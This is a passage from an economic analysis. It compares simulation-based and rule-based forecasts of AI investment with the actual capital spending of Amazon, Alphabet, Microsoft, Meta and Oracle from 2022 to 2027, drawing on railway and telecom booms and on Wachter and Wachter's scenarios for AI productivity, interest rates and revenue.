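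The second mistake has a large effect in the worked example, where better AI raises the desired stock of equipment from $600 billion to $1,500 billion. If firms expect the industry to add only half as much equipment as it really will, they keep ordering until they expect a stock of $1,500 billion, and they end up with $2,400 billion. Another dollar of equipment then earns 29 cents a year instead of 40. After 25 cents of depreciation, the return is about 4%, compared with the 15% that investors required. Greenwood and Hanson's model also makes rapid building expensive, which would restrain orders.

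Shipping companies can order too many ships because they underestimate how much their rivals are building. Publishing every company's orders would correct that mistake, but it would do little to slow a race, in which each firm knows its rivals are building and builds anyway because it hopes to win. Ahamed thinks AI companies are in such a race.

### Adding the record to a simulation

The simplest way to use this history is to cap AI investment at a share of output that some economy has reached before. GATE's planner, which invests $25 trillion in 2025 by default, would then have to stay within that cap. The table applies three historical peaks to world output of $110 trillion and compares the results with the $381 billion that the five largest builders of AI infrastructure spent in 2025.

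| Cap on AI investment | Most the planner could invest in 2025 ($ trillions) | Multiple of the five companies' spending |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | Nearly 70 |
| 7.3% of output (British railways) | 8.0 | 21 |
| 5% of output (American railways) | 5.5 | 14 |
| 1.5% of output (American telecom) | 1.7 | 4 |

Even the lowest cap allows spending well above its actual level. Because the planner would otherwise invest about 24% of output, it would hit any of these caps in the first year. The modeler would then set the spending forecast by choosing the cap, as with a fixed spending rule.

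The caps also depend on whether they are applied to national or world output. The historical shares are shares of national output. Applied to US output of about $30.5 trillion instead of world output, the British cap would allow $2.2 trillion of investment. That may be too strict, because American AI companies sell abroad and can borrow abroad.

A limit on yearly growth would use a different part of the record. In the British figures, spending rose 2.6-fold in the fastest single year of the 1840s. Applied to GATE's starting budget of $305 billion, that limit would allow about $800 billion in 2025. At the British average of 106% a year, spending would take about six years to reach $25 trillion, which GATE's planner reaches in one. In the worked example, firms would reach their desired stock in the third year if spending could grow by at most 106% a year, and in the seventh if the limit were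 the telecom boom's 21%.

A modeler could instead give every year some chance of a bust. Ahamed counts three American railway booms and busts between 1869 and 1896, or about one every nine years. If a bust halves the value of existing equipment and firms know the odds, the expected loss adds about 4 cents to the user cost of 40 cents, and the desired stock falls from $1,500 billion to about $1,290 billion. If firms don't expect the bust, they build the full $1,500 billion and then take the loss. A simulation with unexpected busts could show a boom that ends in disappointment, which GATE's uncertainty option can't do.

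The modeler also has to decide what goes wrong in a bust. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) describes several possible endings for the current boom. AI may raise productivity much less than investors hoped, at least for some years. In the worked example, this lowers the productivity of equipment, z. AI may also work well but earn its builders too little, because customers keep most of the benefit. In the example, this lowers the share of income that firms keep, so investment falls while the rest of the economy prospers. Or a few companies may win while the rest fail and total investment keeps growing, which may leave total spending in the example unchanged.

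### Which manias people remember

Four episodes are a small sample, and people mostly remember manias that ended badly. *This Time Is Different* (Odlyzko 2010) describes a British railway mania in the 1830s that paid its original investors above-market profits. Railway investment grew tenfold between 1834 and 1839, to 2% of GDP. Skeptics had warned about this mania and turned out to be wrong. Odlyzko argues that its success misled investors in the 1840s.

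An estimate of the chance of a bust based only on famous crashes is therefore probably too high. The highest past share is also not a limit on what an economy can do, since Britain's railway spending in 1847 was itself far above any earlier level in that industry. Railway supporters at the time pointed out that Britain had devoted much more to war. In 1814, the year before the Battle of Waterloo, the government spent about 36% of GDP, a third of it borrowed. GATE's 24% for AI is closer to a wartime budget than to any private investment boom in the table.

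Scaling by total investment instead of GDP gives a higher cap. Half of all British investment went to railways in 1847, when the country invested about 15% of its output. Today the world saves about 27% of its output, and half of that would be roughly $15 trillion a year, nearly twice the British cap in the table.

Past manias also give modelers little reason to rely on interest rates to stop a boom. In Britain's third railway mania, in the 1860s, short-term rates at times rose high enough to hurt ordinary businesses, but railway investment kept growing. Odlyzko's explanation is that promoters could pay high rates because they were spending other people's money. The promoters also disguised how much the railways were borrowing. The boom ended with a financial crash in 1866 and a collapse of railway shares in 1867, when investors discovered how much the companies owed.

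### Chips are not railways

By 1850, British investors had put £246 million into railways, or 46% of a year's GDP. If railways had worn out as fast as AI equipment, at 25% a year, replacing them would have cost 11.5% of GDP every year, more than Britain spent on railways at the height of the mania. A country that spent 7.3% of GDP on AI equipment every year could maintain a stock worth only 29% of GDP.

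Because of this difference, an AI bust could be deep but short. In the example of firms that neglect their rivals, the surplus AI equipment would wear out in less than two years if firms stopped buying. Less would remain afterward for others to use cheaply, apart from buildings, power connections and whatever the companies had learned.

Ahamed expects AI investment to recover from any crash, as railway building did, although the crash of 1873 set back the American network by about five years. His comparison depends on how the investment is financed, and he thinks that financing has become more fragile as AI companies rely more on debt. But the companies building most of the data centers are far more profitable than the railways of 1873, which had to sell bonds to fund construction.

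No earlier technology could replace human labor in general. A second railway between two towns mostly shared the traffic of the first, because it created few new passengers and little new cargo. In GATE, more computing power adds workers, so an investment cap based on railways would rule out the growth the simulation is meant to study. The railway record is a better guide while AI can do only some tasks, since the remaining tasks still hold back output. A modeler could keep a historical cap during that period and raise it as automation spreads, but the railway and telecom records don't show how quickly to raise it.

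## Actual spending from 2023 to 2026 against the models

The companies building AI data centers publish their capital spending every quarter, so the models can be checked directly against actual spending. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together spent about $150 billion a year in 2022 and 2023. According to their latest guidance, they will spend more than five times as much in 2026.

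| $ billions | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (guidance) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 220 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 200 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 170 | 250 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 140 | 195 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | about 81 | 105 |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | about 811 | 1,090 |
| Share of US GDP | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% | 3.4% |
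| Share of world output | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

Wachter and Wachter took the figures for 2022 to 2025 from company filings and estimated those for 2027 from signed leases and contracts. The 2026 column uses the midpoints of the guidance that Fitzgerald collected in October. Oracle's entry is a rough estimate because its financial year ends in May. According to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026), Oracle spent about $55.7 billion last financial year and plans to spend $90 billion to $95 billion in the current one. About $81 billion of the two years' spending falls in the twelve months to November 2026. The last row is approximate because it uses GATE's starting value of $110 trillion for world output in every year.

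The table overstates growth from 2025 to 2026 because the 2025 figures for Microsoft and Oracle cover financial years that ended in mid-2025. Going by their quarterly reports, Microsoft spent about $83 billion and Oracle about $34 billion in calendar 2025. Using these figures raises the five companies' total for 2025 to about $410 billion and lowers growth in 2026 from 113% to about 97%.

Forecasts of this spending have mostly been too low. In January the four largest spenders planned to invest at least $640 billion in 2026, and by October they planned to invest $720 billion to $740 billion. None of the five has given a number for 2027. 金融界 reports a forecast from Moody's, and Gibson (2026), in *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027*, reports one from S&P Global Ratings. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reports JPMorgan's, and Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5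 tln in 2027* reports one from the research firm TrendForce.

| Forecaster | What the forecast covers | Spending in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitzgerald | The five companies without Oracle | About $1 trillion |
| Moody's | The five companies and CoreWeave | Over $1 trillion |
| Wachter and Wachter | The five companies | $1.09 trillion |
| S&P Global Ratings | The five companies and SpaceX | Over $1.3 trillion |
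| JPMorgan | All AI capital spending | $1.4 trillion |
| TrendForce | The five companies and four Chinese ones | Over $1.5 trillion |

Most of the disagreement comes from which companies each forecaster counts. JPMorgan expects spending to level off in 2028.

### What the totals leave in and out

These totals cover everything the companies build, including Amazon's warehouses and satellites. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in spending, or about 65%. Fitzgerald puts the share at 73%, which doesn't match his dollar figures. AWS also spends some of that on ordinary storage and databases. If the five companies spent $155 billion on their older businesses in 2026, the same as their total spending in 2022, about $655 billion would be left for AI.

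Some of the growth also comes from higher prices for parts. In April, Meta raised its 2026 spending forecast by $10 billion and gave higher component prices as the main reason. Companies also define capital spending differently. Meta (2026) includes the principal it repays on long equipment leases, while Amazon and Alphabet do not.

The five-company total leaves out some spending. Some of Oracle's customers buy their own chips and install them in Oracle's data centers. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the computing equipment in those data centers is worth 1.3 to 2 times what Oracle's own spending would suggest at the peak of construction. The total also excludes the neoclouds and SpaceX, which took over the AI company xAI in February 2026. *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), an article on a German stock market site, puts 2026 spending at $86 billion for SpaceX, $38 billion for CoreWeave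 and $27 billion for Nebius. SpaceX's figure includes rockets, but AI accounted for about three quarters of its capital spending in the first quarter.

TrendForce expects the five American companies and four Chinese ones (ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu) to spend $957 billion in 2026. SpaceX and the two neoclouds bring the total to about $1.1 trillion, or 1% of world output. This total is probably a better comparison for a model of the whole world than the five companies' 0.7%, but it still leaves out chip factories and research.

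### How close the models came

| Model | What the model implied | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| GATE, default settings (2025) | 24% of world output goes into AI in 2025 | About 0.3% |
| GATE with uncertainty and a research wedge | 15% of world output | About 0.3% |
| Cotra's rule (2020) | The largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025 and $2 billion in 2027 | Probably around $1 billion by 2027 |
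| Davidson's rule for training (2023) | Spending on the largest run grows about 2.6-fold a year once investors notice AI | About 2.4-fold a year |
| Davidson's rule for all AI chips (2023) | Spending grows about 25% a year once investors notice AI | The five companies' capital spending grew by 51%, 69% and about 97% |

The entries for training costs are much less certain than the others, because developers rarely publish what a run costs. In 2024, Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the cost of chips and electricity for the largest runs had multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016. If that trend continued, the cost would pass $1 billion by 2027. This projection is based on older models and excludes staff and failed experiments.

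Cotra's forecast of the cost of a training run was close, though partly by luck. Her rule starts too high and grows too slowly, so it crosses the actual trend at about the time of the comparison. If costs grow 2.4-fold a year from $1 billion in 2027, they would reach her ceiling of roughly $200 billion by about 2033, several years earlier than under her rule. This assumes that someone would pay for such a run.

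Davidson's growth rate for training spending is almost exactly right, but his model starts that growth only once AI is useful enough for investors to notice. Training costs had been growing that fast for years before AI came near that point. His rule for spending on all AI chips was far too slow. If investors had noticed AI at the end of 2023, spending would have roughly doubled by 2026 under his rule, but the five companies' total rose more than fivefold.

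He also expected the largest training run to use about a tenth of the world's AI computing power within a few years. At the worked example's user cost of 40 cents a year per dollar of equipment, the roughly $900 billion of equipment the five companies held at the end of 2025 costs $360 billion a year. A $1 billion run is about 0.3% of this, and would probably be under 1% even if only a third of the equipment served AI. Companies have spent most of the money on something other than the single enormous run at the center of both Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts.

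GATE overestimated spending by a factor of nearly 70, or over 40 with the settings that slow investment turned on. Total spending in 2026, at $1.1 trillion, is still less than a twentieth of what GATE's planner would have invested in 2025. Companies have doubled their spending since Potlogea and Ho argued in 2025 that the world was investing too little, but this doesn't confirm their argument, because companies would also have spent more if they were only following one another.

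The fixed rules did better mainly because they start from actual spending and grow at a limited rate, so they can't be badly wrong after only a few years. A forecast that repeated 2024's growth of 51% would also have been more accurate than GATE, with about $340 billion for 2025 and $515 billion for 2026. These results are weak evidence about which approach will do better over ten years, because growth will have had more time to depart from past rates.

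GATE also forecast that world output would grow by 23% in 2027, which will be easy to check. Moody's doesn't expect AI to raise productivity noticeably across the economy that year. AI spending accounted for about a fifth of the 2.2% growth in US GDP in the year to the end of 2025, according to Wachter and Wachter, but that growth came from building data centers, which would add to GDP even if AI were useless.

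### From spending back to beliefs

Wachter and Wachter work backwards from the spending data to estimate how much AI must have improved if companies are investing sensibly.

Their model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. In any year there is a chance p of a "boom", which multiplies the productivity term z in the AI sector by a fixed factor G. Otherwise z doesn't change. Companies have to choose next year's stock of equipment before they know whether a boom will come, so the mere possibility of one raises the stock they want. Their expected earnings from another dollar of equipment are higher by a factor of

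(1 − p) + p × G^(1−a)

where a is the capital share of one third. With no chance of a boom, this equals one.

To find G, they treat the surge since 2024 as the response to a single boom that nobody foresaw:

1. The companies start with $620 billion of equipment, their estimated stock in 2022.
2. From 2024 to 2027 they spend $226 billion, $381 billion, $755 billion and $1,090 billion, or $2,452 billion in total. The last two numbers are forecasts from June.
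3. The boom multiplies the desired stock by G, as in the worked example, and companies reach the new level in the first year.
4. Over four years they then spend $155 billion on replacement in the first year, $620 billion × (G − 1) on expansion, and a quarter of the larger stock on replacement in each of the other three years.
5. These amounts add up to $2,452 billion if G is about 2.69.

At that value, expansion costs about $1,050 billion and replacement in the three later years costs about $1,250 billion. More than half of the four years' spending therefore goes to replacement, so spending almost four times the value of the original stock implies an improvement of only 2.7 times. October's higher guidance for 2026 raises G only slightly, to 2.74.

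They repeat the calculation for each company, as if it expected to be the only survivor and built solely for its own AI business.

| Company | Spending in 2022 ($ billions) | Spending 2024–2027 ($ billions) | Implied rise in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 700 | 2.0 times |
| Meta | 31 | 441 | 2.5 times |
| Alphabet | 31 | 579 | 3.1 times |
| Microsoft | 24 | 534 | 3.6 times |
| Oracle | 5 | 198 | 6.1 times |

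The ranking mostly reflects what each company owned in 2022. Amazon had many warehouses, which make its AI expansion look smaller. Oracle owned very little, so almost any large data center program would give it a high number. Oracle's managers probably don't believe AI has improved three times as much as Amazon's managers believe it has. They may expect to take customers from larger rivals, and the method can't distinguish that expectation from a belief that the technology has improved.

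### Three scenarios to 2030

In their results for the United States, Wachter and Wachter assume that after 2027 there is a 50% chance of another boom in 2029 and again in 2030, each as large as the first.

| Scenario | Further booms | Chance | AI productivity compared with before the first boom | AI share of output | Addition to GDP by 2030 | Yearly AI spending afterward ($ billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
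| Moderate | None | 25% | 2.7 times | 8% | 5% | 441 |
| Transformative | One | 50% | 7.2 times | 19% | 20% | 1,186 |
| Singularity | Two | 25% | 19.5 times | 39% | 58% | 3,192 |

The AI sector starts at 3.1% of output and grows to about 2.7 times its initial size, which adds the roughly 5% in the first row. That is several times larger than the estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who studied which tasks AI could take over and expected it to raise productivity by about 0.7% over ten years.

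Only the first row of the table comes from spending data. Wachter and Wachter chose odds of 50% because they represent maximum uncertainty, so the table's probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25% reflect uncertainty more than evidence. The average addition to GDP, weighted by those probabilities, is about 26%, and most of it depends on booms that haven't happened.

To match the moderate scenario, spending would have to fall by 60%, from the $1,090 billion estimated for 2027 to $441 billion a year. Analysts expect it to rise instead. 金融界 reports an S&P Global Market Intelligence forecast that the five companies will spend $5.8 trillion from 2026 to 2030, up from $5.3 trillion in an August forecast. Subtracting the amounts for 2026 and 2027 in the first table leaves about $3.9 trillion for the last three years, or $1.3 trillion a year. This is slightly above the spending in the transformative scenario,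 so analysts are in effect forecasting that AI equipment will become about seven times as productive as it was before 2024.

AI executives describe even larger growth. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Wachter and Wachter interpret as 300 million additional workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or $52 trillion in total. That is 22 times their estimate of the AI sector's output in 2027, and reaching it would take three more booms, one more than in the singularity scenario.

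Wachter and Wachter convert each scenario's stock of equipment into data center capacity at $12.5 billion per gigawatt, which gives about 140, 380 and 1,020 gigawatts. At the roughly $41 billion per gigawatt that they cite elsewhere, the same money would build only about 43, 116 and 311 gigawatts.

In the model, the yearly chance of a boom falls to 4% after 2030, a figure inferred from share prices. In May 2026, the dividends on the S&P 500 share index were 1.06% of its price. If investors require a real return of about 8%, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year, and a 4% yearly chance of a boom this size would produce that growth in the AI sector. This inference is weaker than the one from spending because it applies a growth rate for all large American companies to the AI sector and ignores the cash that companies return through share buybacks. If buybacks brought the total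 payout to 3% of the price, expected growth would be 5% and the chance of a boom 3%.

### Interest rates and the price of risk

Wachter and Wachter's headline financial result is that AI raises the safe interest rate by about half a percentage point and the equity premium, the extra return on shares, by about three. Their tables show that both numbers describe an economy in which AI has become the entire economy. With risk aversion of 3, the results are:

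| Economy | Safe interest rate | Equity premium |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3.63% | 0.39% |
| Moderate scenario | 3.81% | 0.42% |
| Transformative scenario | 4.00% | 0.55% |
| Singularity scenario | 4.18% | 1.00% |
| AI makes up all output | 4.16% | 3.53% |

At the AI shares projected for 2030, the premium rises by 0.03 to 0.61 points, which would hardly affect a company planning a data center today. The premium approaches three points only as AI grows to nearly all of the economy, because a boom then changes everyone's income at once.

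The last row also shows why the interest rate moves so little. A 4% chance each year of nearly doubling everyone's consumption raises expected growth by about 3.7 points. The total return on shares rises by the same 3.7 points whatever the level of risk aversion, which affects only how the increase is split between the safe rate and the premium. The safe rate rises by almost two points when risk aversion is 1, but by less than a tenth of a point when it is 6. This is another reason to distrust government bond yields as a forecast of AI growth, since the same boom can appear almost entirely in share prices.

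Government bond yields could rise even less than the safe rate in the model, since faster growth makes public debt safer. Wachter and Wachter estimate that two extra percentage points of growth for 30 years would cut US government debt from about 120% of GDP to about 65%, and that lower fear of default could offset 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of the rise in rates.

In the economy without AI, the model produces a premium of only 0.39%. Elsewhere in the same paper, Wachter and Wachter assume that investors demand five percentage points more for shares than for safe bonds. Because the model produces less than a tenth of that, it may not be a good guide to how far AI would raise the premium.

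### Bubbles, racing and free finance

The factor of 2.7 depends on Wachter and Wachter's assumptions, and the table shows how it changes when one assumption changes. The first alternative is theirs, and the rest follow from their formulas.

| Assumption changed | Implied rise in productivity |
|---|---|
| None | 2.7 times |
| Equipment depreciates at 15% instead of 25% | 2.2 times |
| Companies buy equipment in the years shown in the first table | At least 3.6 times |
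| Half the 2022 stock had nothing to do with AI | 4.4 times |
| The required return rises from 15% to 18.7% | 3.1 times |
| Companies build 1.5 times the efficient amount because they are racing | 1.8 times |
| Companies build three times the efficient amount | 0.9 times |

The original calculation has companies buying most of their equipment in 2024 and replacing what wears out over the next three years. In reality they will buy most of it in 2026 and 2027, so less of it will have worn out by the end of 2027. At 25% depreciation, the spending in the first table would leave them with about $2.2 trillion of equipment by then, which is 3.6 times what they started with and more than the $1.76 trillion they would want in the moderate scenario. If AI doesn't improve again after 2027, they will have built too much, though it may have been reasonable to build for a second boom.

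The addition to GDP depends little on the share of equipment that serves AI. If half of the original $620 billion went to warehouses and other non-AI uses, and companies kept that half unchanged, AI must have improved by a factor of 4.4 to explain the rest. But the AI sector would also have started half as large, so the addition to GDP would still be about 5%.

Racing between companies would lower the estimates more. If Rungcharoenkitkul's estimate of 1.5 times the efficient investment applies to the companies' stock of equipment, and they weren't already racing in 2022, the real improvement in AI is 1.8 times and the gain in GDP falls by half. If the stock is three times the efficient amount, the implied improvement disappears. The company-by-company calculation was partly meant to answer this objection, but it also gives a high number for a company that expects to defeat its rivals.

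In a pure bubble, the improvement isn't real and the desired stock has stayed at $620 billion. With $2.2 trillion installed, another dollar of equipment would earn about 17 cents a year, less than the 25 cents it loses to depreciation. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that spending data can't rule this out, and say that if the boom fails to appear, the result will be "the largest misallocation of capital in history".

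The assumption of free finance pushes the estimate in the other direction. The required return drops out of the calculation only if it stays constant. If it rose by 3.7 points, as it does in the model economy where AI makes up all output, companies would need a larger improvement to justify the same spending. Limits on borrowing also hold spending below what companies believe is worthwhile. Supplier guarantees have the opposite effect, and if they lowered the required return to 12%, the factor would be 2.4. These effects are all modest compared with the possible effect of racing, so the estimate depends mostly on whether the companies are competing for a larger market or for one another's customers.

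### Spending and revenue in 2026

Revenue would help settle that question, because customers pay only for what they find useful. The five companies spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in the latest quarter, up 118% from $105.8 billion a year earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). Their cloud businesses grew more slowly.

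| Company | Cloud revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Growth in cloud revenue over a year | Growth in capital spending over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $46 billion | 39% | 102% (AWS only) |
| Microsoft | $33 billion | 48% | About 30% |
| Alphabet | About $30 billion | 103% | 114% |

Alphabet's revenue is an estimate. Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* gave cloud revenue of more than $70 billion a year at the end of 2025, growing 48%, and growth has since reached 103%. Part of the jump may be one-time revenue from selling its own AI chips to customers, which Alphabet expected to begin in 2026. Microsoft's 30% comes from subtracting the other companies' spending from Fitzgerald's total, and a change in how Microsoft accounts for leases probably lowered it.

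Revenue depends on all the equipment a company has, while capital spending only adds to that equipment, so the usual comparison of their growth rates is misleading. By the method used above, the five companies' equipment grew by about 30% in 2025 and will grow by about 65% in 2026. Combined cloud revenue at the three companies rose by about 55% in the year to the third quarter. Revenue per dollar of equipment has therefore stayed roughly level, or fallen slightly, while spending doubled. In the worked example, this ratio also returns to its starting level once firms have expanded to their desired stock.

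The three cloud businesses together bring in about $155 billion a year more than they did a year ago. At a user cost of 40 cents per dollar of equipment, the roughly $210 billion of equipment that the five companies added in 2025 has to earn about $84 billion a year, and the $590 billion they are adding in 2026 has to earn about $235 billion. Revenue growth looks sufficient to cover the equipment that was already running, but not the equipment that is still arriving. Electricity and staff costs also have to come out of that revenue first.

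Cloud revenue includes ordinary storage and servers as well as AI. Microsoft is one of the few companies to report AI separately. In March 2026 its AI business was bringing in $37 billion a year, up 123%, while its capital spending for the quarter was up 84%. AI revenue grew by a larger percentage but from a much smaller base, so in annual terms it rose by about $20 billion while capital spending rose by about $56 billion.

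Some revenue is circular, as when an AI lab pays its cloud bill with money from investors rather than from people who use AI. Anthropic pays Amazon and Alphabet for computing power, so adding its revenue to theirs counts some of the same dollars twice. Some AI also earns money without any cloud revenue, as at Meta, which uses it to choose advertisements and has no public cloud business.

PYMNTS surveyed 180 senior technology executives at large American companies between May and July. Of these, 73% expected to raise their AI budgets over the next year, and none planned to cut them. Investors are more doubtful. In Bank of America's November survey of fund managers, 52% expected at least one of the big data center companies to announce a cut in capital spending within six months, and only 16% wanted companies in general to invest more.

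Revenue is also weak evidence of demand during a shortage, because cloud companies can sell computing power only as fast as new equipment arrives. Their revenue would have grown by about the same amount whether customers wanted a little more than was available or ten times more. Rents on existing chips are more informative, because a rent is close to what one more unit of equipment earns. Rents on Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, rose during 2026 while the five companies were adding equipment faster than ever. If companies had been building far more than customers wanted, rents would have fallen.
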